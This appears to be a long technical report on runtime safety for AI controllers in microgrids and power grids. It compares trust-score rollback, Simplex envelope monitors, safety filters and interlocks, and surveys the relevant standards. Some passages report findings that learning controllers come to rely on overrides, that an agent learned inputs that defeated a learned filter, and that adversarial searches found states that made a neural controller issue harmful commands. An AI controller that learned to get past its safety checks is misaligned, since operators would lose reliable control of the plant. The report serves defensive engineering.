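| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, with a penalty for each blocked move | 776 | 919 |

The player trained with the shield won 208 fewer games when it was removed, compared with 43 fewer for the player trained without it. Penalising blocked moves closed less than half of the gap in unshielded play.

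Other studies are more favourable to training with overrides. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents kept much of their advantage after losing the shield, especially when it was withdrawn gradually, though some safety violations remained. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that training with the filter improved performance when the filter was on and reduced rapid switching. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and operation so that the robot learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a suitable filter need not reduce final performance.

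These results are consistent if the outcome depends mainly on whether the override stays the same. The favourable proof assumes a filter that always keeps the system safe, and no rollback gate is guaranteed to do that. Its threshold may change, its score may miss a fault, or the diesel generator may be out for repair. Engineers should therefore treat any change to the gate as a change to the controller, and test the controller in simulation with the gate switched off. All of these experiments used games or robots, so the size of the effect in an energy plant is unknown.

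Whether the mechanism fails can also depend on the controller's learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that some algorithms learn as if no override existed, while others change their behaviour to avoid overrides that reduce their reward. The second kind may learn to act safely, but may also learn to get past the check. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter. Rewarding an AI controller for keeping its trust score high is therefore risky.

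The simplest protection is to stop the controller from learning during operation, train new versions offline and validate each one before use. If the controller must keep learning, engineers should track how often the gate intervenes. If that rate rises under similar weather and load, the controller may have begun to rely on the gate's interventions.

### Handing over to an operator

Gazos and colleagues describe how operators move from live operation to design work when a microgrid becomes autonomous, and help to choose training data. But the AI controller cannot produce a new response to an event outside its training, so the system calls in a person when one occurs. That person has to take over a microgrid that is already deteriorating, without having followed how it got there.

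FirstEnergy's operators had an easier task, since they were on duty and monitoring the grid was their job, but they still took about an hour and a half to recognise what was happening. With no alarms, they assumed the grid was normal. When the neighbouring utility AEP called about a line that had tripped and reconnected at 14:27, an operator dismissed the information as wrong or irrelevant. Charts on the control-room wall kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid reading, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. A few charts with direct analogue connections still worked, but they mainly showed frequency, which was of little use for finding overloaded lines.

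The case shows that experienced operators can miss a failure even while they keep receiving correct information by telephone. However, this is field evidence from one control room, and nobody had told the operators that their tools had failed. An announced rollback should go better, so the hour and a half is not an estimate of how long a takeover lasts.

An operator can help only if there is enough time left. In the earlier example where the microgrid's gate acts at 24.2% charge, there is no time to spare, so the rollback has to start the diesel generator automatically. If the gate acts at 60%, the operator has 43 minutes before the generator must start, so it is reasonable to ask the operator for a decision.

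The operator also needs to see the most important information first. In 2003, the regional coordinator MISO received signals that breakers had opened in FirstEnergy's network, but its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the openings. Around 15:00, MISO's analysis software listed several hundred violations. A rollback message for the microgrid should instead begin with the battery's charge, the minutes left before it reaches the floor, what the fallback has already done and which readings are suspect.

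Some remedies are no longer practical by the time an operator takes over. After 15:42, FirstEnergy's staff discussed a complete restart of the control system, which turned out to be the only way to fix the alarms. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even fewer tools during the restart. For the microgrid, a full restart and manual control are best practised on a quiet afternoon with a full battery. Regular practice would also keep the operators familiar with a plant they no longer run every day.

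## How does it compare with safety-envelope monitors?

A safety-envelope monitor checks whether a simpler controller could still keep the plant safe. Unlike a trust score, it does not use the AI controller's confidence.

Trust scores and envelope monitors can give opposite results. On the festival evening described earlier, the trust score falls, but an envelope monitor would leave the AI controller in control because the battery, even discharging at full power, would take 72 minutes to drop from 80% to its floor. On the winter evening, the trust score is excellent, but an envelope monitor would have removed the AI controller before the charge fell to 22%.

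### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for an envelope monitor is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Its advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. In an energy plant, this would be the AI controller. Its baseline controller is simpler, and engineers have proved that it keeps the plant safe from any condition in its recoverable set. A decision module chooses between the two at every control step:

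1. The AI controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out where the plant could be one step later if it followed the command.
3. If the plant would stay safe during the step and end it inside the recoverable set, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over immediately.

If the plant starts in the recoverable set, it stays safe, because at each step either the plant remains in that set or control passes to another controller that can keep it safe from its current state. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI controller computes its commands, so it holds whether the network is well trained, broken or hacked.

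The decision module has to check for recoverability because a plant that is safe now may already be impossible to keep safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a small rover whose baseline controller brakes. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. It must also keep a clearance of 0.2 metres, and another 0.01 metres allows for gaps between its sensors, so it must start braking by the time an obstacle is 0.41 metres away. If it is still at top speed at 0.3 metres, it has its full clearance but can't stop soon enough to keep it.

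### Barrier certificates and the switching rule

Stopping distance is easy to calculate, but an electrical network has many voltages and currents that affect each other. A barrier certificate reduces them to one number. It is a function h of the plant's condition that is negative in every unsafe condition, and which the baseline controller keeps from crossing zero. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, require that under the baseline controller

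dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

where σ is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. At h = 0, the rate of change therefore cannot be negative. Further from the boundary h may fall, but only at a limited speed.

The example microgrid has a simple barrier certificate. If the baseline controller starts the diesel generator, and the load never exceeds 0.5 MW, a suitable function in percentage points is

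h = charge − 20 − 0.83 × (minutes until the generator can carry the load)

With the generator off, the wait is five minutes, so h is zero at 24.2% charge. Once the baseline controller starts the generator, the charge falls by at most 0.83 points a minute. The last term also shrinks by 0.83 points a minute, so h does not fall, and the battery is still at 20% or more when the generator takes over.

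The AI controller may leave the generator off, and h can then fall by 0.83 points a minute. A decision module that acts once a minute must therefore switch when h is 0.83 or less, which corresponds to a charge of 25.0% or less.

In most plants h does not change at a steady rate. Damare and colleagues predict its value one control period η ahead with a Taylor series, and switch when even a pessimistic prediction reaches zero:

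ĥ = h + h′η + h″η²/2 + …

switch if ĥ − λ ≤ 0

The λ term is an upper bound on what the shortened series leaves out, calculated over all conditions within the plant's operating limits. Because the bound holds only inside those limits, the module also switches if the plant could leave them within one period. Engineers do the difficult calculations in advance, so during operation the module only evaluates a polynomial, which takes much less computation than finding every condition the plant could reach.

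This rule needs less battery reserve than a trust score does. The reserves of 26.7% to 43% calculated earlier had to cover the minutes before the score reacted to a fault. The envelope monitor reacts to the charge itself, so 25.0% is enough for any fault in the AI controller.

### A microgrid with a neural voltage controller

Damare and colleagues tested the design on a microgrid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator, using RTDS, a detailed simulator that runs at the speed of a real power system. A neural network set the solar inverter's voltage every 3.2 milliseconds, and the voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV. The baseline was a conventional droop controller, which adjusts voltage in proportion to power.

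The network was faster than the droop controller in all three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Time to settle, droop controller | Time to settle, neural controller | Harmful states found in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to the main grid | 102.3 ms | 67.5 ms | 8 |
| Solar and diesel, islanded | 108.8 ms | 76.8 ms | 6 |
| Solar, diesel and battery, islanded | 115.7 ms | 81.1 ms | 5 |

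The last column comes from an attack that searched for small changes to the plant's starting state that would make the network issue a dangerous command. All 19 states it found led to a voltage violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the monitor. In the 100 ordinary runs for each arrangement, the monitor never had to act. Ordinary testing would probably have missed these failures, which is a good argument for a guarantee that does not depend on the network.

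A monitor can also be safe but useless if it intervenes far too early. To measure this, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs with the main grid connected, the monitor switched after an average of 127.4 steps, and the voltage would have exceeded the limit after an average of 130.2. The switch therefore came about 9 milliseconds before the violation, when the voltage was 0.5% below the limit.

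These results depend on an accurate model and correct measurements. The barrier certificate came from a simplified model whose voltages differed from those in RTDS by at most 0.21%, and a real microgrid's voltages could easily differ from the model's by more. The proof also assumes that the decision module receives the plant's true state, so it does not cover an attacker who falsifies the monitor's readings.

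The 2022 proof also assumed that the model's equations were exact, and the tests kept the battery in one mode throughout each run. A 2024 revision, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, allows an approximate model if engineers know a bound on its error. It also allows plants that change modes, as a battery does between charging and discharging. The monitor still switched controllers only a few control periods before a violation.

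### Giving control back and retraining

In the original Simplex design, the AI controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. Neural Simplex, a version by Phan and colleagues, returns control to the AI automatically based on the plant's condition. One of its rules simulates the AI controller on a model of the plant and returns control if no new switch would occur within a set number of steps. Another returns control once the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. TRAP instead returns control after a run of good scores.

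Damare and colleagues use a version of the second rule:

h ≥ m × η × |h′|

h would then take at least m control periods to reach zero at its current rate of change. Raising m from 2 to 4 lengthened the average time under the droop controller from 7 to 16 steps in the grid-connected arrangement. In the example microgrid, returning control at 29.2% charge with the generator off would prevent another switch for at least five minutes, even at full discharge. Such a gap may not always be necessary, since Jäger and colleagues suggest that a large enough recoverable set may prevent rapid switching by itself. In three runs of the delivery robot they studied, the fallback took over once per run on average and for at most 1.05 seconds.

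A plant can be healthy even if its AI controller has not improved. A faulty controller could drain the microgrid's battery to 25%, lose control, regain it and do the same again. The microgrid would stay safe but keep starting its generator. Neural Simplex therefore retrains the AI controller's neural network while the baseline controller is in charge. At each step, software simulates what the network's command would have done, penalises the command if the plant would have become unrecoverable, and updates the network.

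For the rover, about 71,000 such updates cut the test runs that triggered the monitor from 100 to 8 in 1,000, and the rover reached its target in 970 runs instead of 865. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less. In a simulated artificial pancreas with a deliberately undertrained network, the runs that triggered the monitor fell from 1,000 to 0. Neither the rover nor the pancreas is an energy system. In Damare and colleagues' microgrid, retraining removed every known weakness when m was 3 or 4, but they tested the retrained networks on the same harmful states used for retraining.

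The penalty seems to matter a great deal. Phan and colleagues also trained controllers for a simulated pendulum by replacing each dangerous command with a safe one and letting the network learn only from the replacement. Those networks produced a dangerous command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with a penalty for the original command produced none. The networks trained without the penalty had come to depend on the override, as the robot teams did.

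Simplex's guarantee does not depend on the network, so retraining it during operation is acceptable. A plant that also uses a trust score should collect training samples during operation but retrain the network offline, because each update would need a new threshold.

### When nobody can prove the baseline safe

Many good controllers, including most optimisers and neural networks, are too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces this verification with a check at every step. The baseline controller proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the AI controller's command and ends with the plant in a state it can hold indefinitely. The decision module simulates the sequence. If the whole sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. Otherwise, it continues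 with the last sequence that passed.

Suppose the microgrid's battery is at 40% and the AI controller commands it to discharge at 0.4 MW. The baseline controller might propose a plan in which the battery supplies 0.4 MW for one minute, then up to 0.5 MW for five minutes while the generator starts, after which the generator takes over. The charge would never fall below 35.2%, so the module accepts the plan and allows the AI controller's command. A minute later, the baseline controller proposes a new plan. If that plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the system continues with the old plan and starts the generator.

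Mehmood and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe even if both controllers are faulty, as long as the first stored sequence is safe and the module's checks are correct. They tested the idea on simulated F-16 aircraft, using neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart as the baseline. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. Adding the runtime checks, set to 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. The checks cut this distance to 1,600 feet, which reduced needless detours.

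This approach requires more computing during operation and relies more heavily on the plant model. A car can end its sequence by stopping at the roadside, but a microgrid has to keep supplying power, so its final condition is safe only while the diesel lasts.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing the controller

A milder kind of monitor, usually called a safety filter, leaves the AI controller in place and changes its command only as much as necessary. At each step, it solves a small optimisation problem:

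minimise (u − u_AI)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here u is the command sent to the plant, and α sets how quickly the plant may approach the boundary. With α at 0.2 per minute and the microgrid's battery at 26%, h is 1.8 and may fall by 0.37 points in the next minute. That allows a discharge of 0.22 MW, so the filter would reduce a 0.4 MW command to 0.22 MW.

This avoids the jolt of changing controllers, but the closest safe command for the battery may be a bad one for the island. If customers need the full 0.4 MW and the generator is off, some of them lose power. Switching to the baseline controller at 25% would have started the generator, which the filter cannot do by adjusting battery power. The optimisation can also have no solution at some step, as Mehmood and colleagues point out, so the system still needs a fallback. Computing time is a smaller problem. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based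 Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives a direct formula for equipment that has to act too often to run a standard solver.

Filters are harder to build for a whole grid. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) describes a filter that adjusts inverter power to keep frequency within limits after a generator fails. The ideal version guarantees this in the paper's simplified model, but it needs data from the entire network and a central computer. The practical version runs separately at each inverter and uses only the local frequency and its rate of change. It loses the guarantee and provides only an estimate of how far frequency might go outside its limits. The possible deviation grows with errors in the frequency estimate, and an inverter with no spare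 power cannot make the correction at all.

Those frequency errors can be large, as they were for inverters during the Blue Cut Fire. Dall'Anese and colleagues add that calculating the rate of change of a noisy frequency signal amplifies the noise, so engineers have to design the measurement and the filter together.

### A runtime shield for switching power lines

A shield filters actions that can't be scaled down, such as opening a line. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one in Grid2Op, a widely used grid simulator. At each step, the AI controller could disconnect one line or do nothing. The shield simulated the result one step ahead, blocked any action that would load a line above 98% of its thermal limit, and replaced it with doing nothing.

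Malik disconnected a line in a small 14-bus network (a bus is a connection point) and measured how many of 200 steps the grid survived, averaged over 20 episodes:

| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| AI controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level AI controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

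The shield tripled survival time, but lines still exceeded their limits. Malik calls safety an invariant that the shield enforces regardless of the AI controller's quality, but the 114% loading contradicts that. The limits were probably exceeded because doing nothing has not been verified as safe. If the outage has already overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded. The 98% rule would even block an action that cut the loading from 120% to 105%.

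The shield blocked only one action in every four episodes, so most of the improvement in the best result probably came from the two-level controller, which chooses a goal for the network's layout before any action. Malik did not run that controller without the shield in the outage test, so how much the shield contributed is unknown.

All the controllers survived the full 200 steps on a larger grid that none of them had trained on. Peak loading was 88% for the original AI controller without a shield and 87% for the two-level controller with one, so these runs give no evidence that the shield was necessary on this grid. The paper lists 118 buses and 59 lines for the grid, which is too few lines to connect all the buses, so its figures need some caution.

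### Do envelope monitors make trust scores unnecessary?

There is a strong case for safety-envelope monitors. An envelope monitor protects the plant when the controller is confident but wrong, and when a fault develops too quickly for a trust score to catch. It needs no examples of past failures to set a threshold. It also causes few unnecessary interventions, since it acts only near a limit, where caution is justified.

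The monitor's guarantee has conditions, however, and the most fragile is that the plant model is accurate. If the microgrid's battery has aged to 0.75 MWh but the model still uses 1 MWh, the monitor allows the AI controller one more minute of full discharge at 25.1% charge. The charge falls to 24.0% in that minute and to 18.4%, below the battery's floor, in the five minutes the generator takes to start. A trust score that compares predicted with measured changes in charge could reveal the ageing weeks earlier, on any day the battery is in use.

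The monitor also depends on accurate sensor readings. If the charge reading sticks at 60%, h stays at 35.8 and the monitor never acts, although a score based on distance from the training data may still fall. Phan and colleagues assume full knowledge of the plant's state, and note that reconstructing it from incomplete measurements is prone to error.

It may not be possible to compute a safe set for a large grid. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, point out that most earlier certificates for power systems simplify away the network equations and therefore leave out the voltages at individual buses. Other certificates are neural networks that researchers have checked only by testing. The paper's method keeps the full equations and combines a filter with an offline proof that frequency and voltage stay within limits. It has been demonstrated on standard test networks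 of up to 39 buses, while a national grid has thousands. The proof also doesn't cover moments when equipment reaches a hard limit or a switch operates, which are common in a serious disturbance.

The difficulty also arises outside grids. The safety certificate in Haroon and colleagues' study held for a pendulum and a simple drone but failed its numerical check for a drone with 12 state variables. The learned controller still flew that drone without any overrides, so a controller can perform well in tests even when its safety certificate fails.

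A score may also warn earlier. Suppose a fault makes the microgrid's AI controller discharge the battery at full power from 60% charge, when the generator should be sharing the load. The envelope monitor acts after 42 minutes, when the charge reaches 25%. A score that detects the fault in ten minutes leaves the battery at about 52%, which gives an operator time to investigate. If the fault instead makes the AI controller run the generator all day unnecessarily, the monitor never acts, because wasting diesel doesn't breach a safety limit. But a score can miss both faults if the AI controller is confidently wrong. Direct comparisons on the same energy plant seem to be lacking, so nobody knows how often a score would warn before the monitor acts.

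Some designs use the AI controller's own estimates and still have a proven guarantee. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes a method that chooses between a learned controller and a fallback according to the learned controller's estimate of future reward. The paper proves that the plant still reaches its target and stays there if the fallback alone would have done so. It also states that the method does not detect or prevent violations of limits. In the microgrid, the battery might drop to 10% before reliably returning to 60%.

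If the microgrid's owners could install only one mechanism, the envelope monitor would be the better choice, because it protects against the failure that matters most and its safe set can be computed in a few lines of arithmetic. This option is not yet available for a national grid, because no one has a verified envelope for one.

### Using both

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of a Simplex layer as letting an AI controller act only while certain assumptions and safety conditions hold. That suggests using the envelope monitor to check the safety conditions and the trust score to help check the assumptions.

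In the microgrid, the two could work together as follows:

| | Battery well above the switching point | Battery near the switching point |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust score** | The AI controller has full authority | The baseline controller takes over |
| **Low trust score** | The gate limits battery power and alerts the operator | The baseline controller takes over earlier |

The envelope check comes last, just before the command reaches the inverter, and a high trust score never overrides it. A low score can make the check stricter. For example, the monitor could respond to poor predictions by assuming that the battery holds only 0.5 MWh. It would then calculate that the charge could fall by up to 1.67 percentage points a minute, and would switch at 30% instead of 25%. That would have kept the aged battery above its floor.

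The AI controller should regain full authority only when the plant is far from its limits and the controller's trust score has recovered. If the plant's condition were the only check, a faulty controller would regain authority once the plant was far from its limits. Checking only the score could restore a good controller's authority when the battery is nearly empty. The two checks should also use different measurements where possible, such as battery voltage for one and metered charge for the other.

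On a larger network, engineers can layer the same checks without a complete proof. In Zhang's distribution network, for example, they could add a separate check that the batteries hold enough charge for the evening peak, which neither the score nor the single-hour fallback covers. This check could trigger the handover while the fallback still has enough charge to use, though it would not amount to a barrier certificate.

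## How does it compare with conventional interlocks, and what do the rules require?

An interlock is simpler than a trust score or an envelope monitor. It blocks an action or disconnects equipment when a measurement reaches a fixed limit. Suppose the example microgrid has a relay that measures the battery's voltage directly and opens its main switch at the voltage that normally corresponds to 15% charge. The gate and the envelope monitor should both have acted well before then, so the relay matters only if both have failed. It protects the battery but not the customers, because opening the switch while the diesel generator is off blacks out the island.

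### How an interlock earns its credit

Safety engineers give a protective device credit when they count on it to reduce a risk by a stated amount. They can give the relay credit because its job is small enough to check completely. A technician can lower a test voltage and confirm that the relay trips at the right point. The relay also has its own sensor, wiring and power supply, so whatever breaks the AI controller probably won't break the relay.

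The designers of a conventional interlock can choose which way it usually fails. If the relay has to supply current to hold the switch closed, a broken wire or a lost power supply opens the switch, and the fault is obvious. Most grid protection relays instead send current from a station battery to trip a breaker, so a flat battery disables them without any visible effect on the grid. Utilities accept this risk because needless trips are so disruptive, and they reduce it by adding backup relays and monitoring the battery.

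Some faults, such as welded contacts, leave a relay looking normal but unable to trip. Engineers call these dangerous undetected failures. Only a test or a real emergency reveals them, so the risk reduction credited to a relay depends partly on periodic testing.

### The probability of failing on demand

Suppose dangerous undetected failures occur at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ an hour, or about once in 114 years, and a technician tests the relay once a year (T = 8,760 hours). The chance that the relay has failed t hours after a test is about λt. It starts at zero and reaches 0.88% just before the next test, so the average over the year is

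PFD = λT / 2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00438

PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. The relay would fail to act in 0.44% of emergencies, or one in 228.

Now suppose there are three relays, and the switch opens when any two of them call for it. This arrangement, known as two-out-of-three voting, fails when at least two relays have failed. There are three possible pairs, and each pair has failed with probability (λt)². The average of 3(λt)² over the year is

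PFD = (λT)² = 0.00876² = 0.000077

That is roughly 0.008%, but only if the relays fail independently. Three relays of the same model may share a manufacturing defect, or the same technician may have set all three wrongly. If a share β of the failures has a common cause, the result becomes

PFD = ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT / 2

With β at 0.1, this is 0.000062 + 0.000438, or about 0.05%. Shared failures account for almost 90% of the total, so adding more relays of the same kind would hardly help.

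IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below are for functions that a plant needs no more than once a year:

| Level | Probability of failing on demand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | One relay, if the yearly test misses a tenth of the failures for 20 years (1.3%) |
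| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | One relay, perfect yearly test (0.44%) |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | Two out of three, a tenth of failures shared (0.05%) |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | Two out of three, fully independent (0.008%) |

The PFD has to cover the whole chain from sensor to switch. If the three relays operate a single switch that fails at the same rate as a relay, the total is 0.05% + 0.44% = 0.49%, which is back in SIL 2. Testing more often can be cheaper than adding relays, since a single relay has a PFD of 0.037% if a monthly test finds every fault.

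A low PFD is not enough to claim a safety integrity level. IEC 61508 also sets requirements for redundancy and the development process, because design mistakes have no hourly rate that could be included in the PFD.

### How voting reduces needless trips

Suppose each relay also gives a false trip signal at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, or once in 11 years. Two relays that can each open the switch alone would cause a needless trip every 5.7 years. With two-out-of-three voting, a single false signal doesn't open the switch, but the relay needs repair. If repairs take a day and the relays are independent, a second false signal would coincide with the first about once in 7,900 years. If a tenth of the false signals share a cause, the interval between needless trips falls to about 114 years, which is still ten times as long as with one relay.

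Voting among three copies of a trust score would help much less, because networks that learned from the same data tend to miss the same faults. If the copies had the relay's failure rate but shared 90% of their failures, voting would reduce the PFD only from 0.44% to 0.39%.

### Why a learned trust score has no comparable figure

A relay's failure rate is estimated from the records of many similar relays that wore out at random times. The software that computes a trust score does not wear out, but if it misses a fault on a certain winter evening, it will miss the same fault on every identical evening. Its failure probability therefore depends on how often the plant meets situations in which the software misses a fault.

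Engineers have long required a rigorous development process for ordinary software instead of a failure rate. In aircraft, they have conventionally verified numerical safety objectives only for hardware, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). The paper offers an initial method for translating such objectives into performance requirements for learned components, so there may eventually be a comparable figure for them.

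The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, states that testing currently gives a confidence interval for an AI system's error rate rather than a hard upper bound. Like the conformal guarantees, this interval depends on the test data resembling the data seen in operation.

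The number of tests is a further obstacle. If a score has to miss fewer than a share p of faults, and engineers want 95% confidence in that, the number of consecutive detections they need is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This comes to 29 faults for p = 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The microgrid has about one real fault a year, so reaching 299 would take about 300 years. Simulation can supply enough faults, but they are representative only if engineers already know what kinds to expect. The count also restarts with each new version of the model. For comparison, the 10% miss tolerance in Zhang's distribution network is at the weakest edge of SIL 1.

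Periodic testing is also less useful for a trust score than for a relay. Testing a relay shows whether it still works, but rerunning last year's test cases on an unchanged trust score will give last year's results, even if the battery has aged and the score no longer suits the plant.

### The three mechanisms compared

| | Trust-based rollback | Envelope monitor | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it measures** | The AI controller's inputs, outputs and past predictions | The plant's condition, interpreted through a model | One physical quantity against a fixed limit |
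| **Speed** | One reading to many minutes | One control step, from milliseconds to a minute | Usually milliseconds to seconds |
| **Failure direction** | Often silent, with the score still high | Silent if the model or a sensor is wrong | Chosen by design, with a few hidden failures |
| **Evidence** | Mostly simulated tests | A proof that depends on the plant model | Failure records, periodic tests and a calculated PFD |
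| **Typical false action** | Removes a good controller in unfamiliar but harmless conditions | Takes over too early near a limit | Trips on a wrong setting or during a fault elsewhere |

The interlock has the best evidence that it works, but it takes the crudest action. It also applies its limit regardless of the situation, so it reliably fails if the limit is wrong. In the Blue Cut Fire, inverters with a fixed limit of 57 Hz tripped because they misread the grid frequency as below that limit.

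### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one that aims to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". A trust score fits this definition awkwardly because it reflects how reliable the AI controller seems, rather than a specific hazardous event such as the battery reaching 20% before the generator can start. To be a safety function, the gate would need a stated event to prevent and evidence that it prevents that event.

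Established functional-safety standards mostly do not cover AI, and some forbid it, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. It gives the same advice about dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself after a fault. Automatic rollback is arguably a form of this. The committee is reviewing both recommendations.

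TR 5469 fills part of the gap by sorting uses of AI along two scales. One is how close the AI comes to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the microgrid |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and may decide automatically | A learned score that is the only trigger for starting the generator |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A learned diagnostic that warns of a failing relay |
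| B1 and B2 | Used only during development | A tool that helps engineers write the relay's logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A gate that makes the relay's job rarer |
| D | Isolated, with no effect on the safety function | A diesel-price forecast on a separate computer |

The other scale, Classes I to III, measures how well engineers can verify the technology. Existing standards are enough for Class I, but Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that reduces the risk enough, even at level C. Deep-learning models are more likely to be Class II or III. At levels A to C, the scheme allows learning only during development, so a controller that keeps learning in operation has to be at level D, which would require isolating it from the safety function.

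Much of TR 5469 reads like a description of trust scoring. It accepts monitors that use AI, provided engineers can justify how independent the monitor is from the system it monitors. It suggests graceful degradation, a controlled reduction in what the system does, when an output becomes less certain. It also accepts, in principle, a return to an earlier state. But it warns about overconfident classifiers and uncalibrated confidence values.

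A technical report gives information, not requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing requirements in the TS 22440 series. Part 1 covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Comments on a draft of part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's listing for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

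IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants, including non-nuclear power stations. Under a rule relevant to rollback, engineers may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a protective layer in the ordinary control system, which corresponds to a PFD of 10%. To claim more, they must build the layer to the full safety standard. The layer must also be independent of whatever causes the hazard. Engineers would have trouble justifying even the tenfold claim for a trust gate that runs on the AI controller's computer and uses the same sensors.

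### Guidance and rules for grids and reactors

The official text that comes closest to describing an automatic rollback is guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025. The agencies advise owners of critical infrastructure to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when an AI system's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. They also advise owners to maintain a known good state and be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They want owners to know how false alarms compare with the base rate of real faults. This base-rate problem gave the microgrid more than 500 false rollbacks a year.

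The guidance is voluntary and contains no method for choosing a threshold. It recommends limiting AI control of equipment without a human in the loop. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is a briefing from an industrial supplier working group that the International Society of Automation supported, but it is not an official position of the society. It rules out generative AI for autonomous control where a failure would have severe consequences, and treats deterministic machine learning as more acceptable. For nuclear plants, it recommends restricting AI in any safety-related application.

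Determinism is a doubtful way to distinguish conventional interlocks from AI controllers, since a frozen neural network can be deterministic and still wrong. The briefing gives a more useful example from the 1990s, when engineers upgrading nuclear plants found that the software in digital replacements was too large to verify formally. For certain very high-impact systems, they wrapped the complex device in a simple logic device that they could test fully. Putting an AI controller behind an interlock follows the same pattern.

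NERC's rules for the North American grid apply more to the stored versions than to the score. The version of its CIP-010 standard that took effect in 2022 requires utilities to record a baseline configuration for their more important control systems. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, installed and custom software, open network ports and security patches. Utilities must authorise changes from the baseline and update the record within 30 days. NERC has since drafted a revision for virtual machines.

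These items are a useful start for a validated configuration, but they do not specifically include model weights, input scaling or tested plant conditions. A utility would presumably need to authorise both the current and the earlier version in advance, because a rollback that takes seconds leaves no time for approval. Many plants also fall outside the rule. The example microgrid is far too small, and the fleet of 2,000 batteries, at 1,000 MW, would probably fall below the 1,500 MW threshold for generation control centres.

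US reactor rules already require protection systems to have most of the advantages of a relay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) general design criteria for water-cooled power reactors require a protection system that operators can test, that fails into a safe or otherwise acceptable state, and that stays intact when a control system fails. The criteria don't prohibit an AI controller from running a pump, but the shutdown system cannot depend on that controller.

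Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, summarise the NRC's newer work on AI. They report that in its 2024 assessment of gaps in the rules, the NRC expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles and identifies failure modes that include unfamiliar conditions, rare inputs and the lack of a reference for judging whether an output is correct. They also say the NRC anticipates autonomous operation in its proposed 2026 Part 57 rule for microreactors. The team works for a company that develops a system of this kind, so it has an interest in how people read these documents.

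### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. Providers of these systems have duties on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a rollback could help a provider comply.

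None of these duties applies to grid operators yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, 16 months after the original date, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Private operators' systems already in service on those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

The same regulation narrows "safety component" to exclude AI that only optimises performance or automates a task, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The microgrid's AI controller exists to save diesel, so it would probably be excluded if independent protection handled every dangerous failure. Without that protection, its failure could black out the island in winter, so it would probably count as a safety component.

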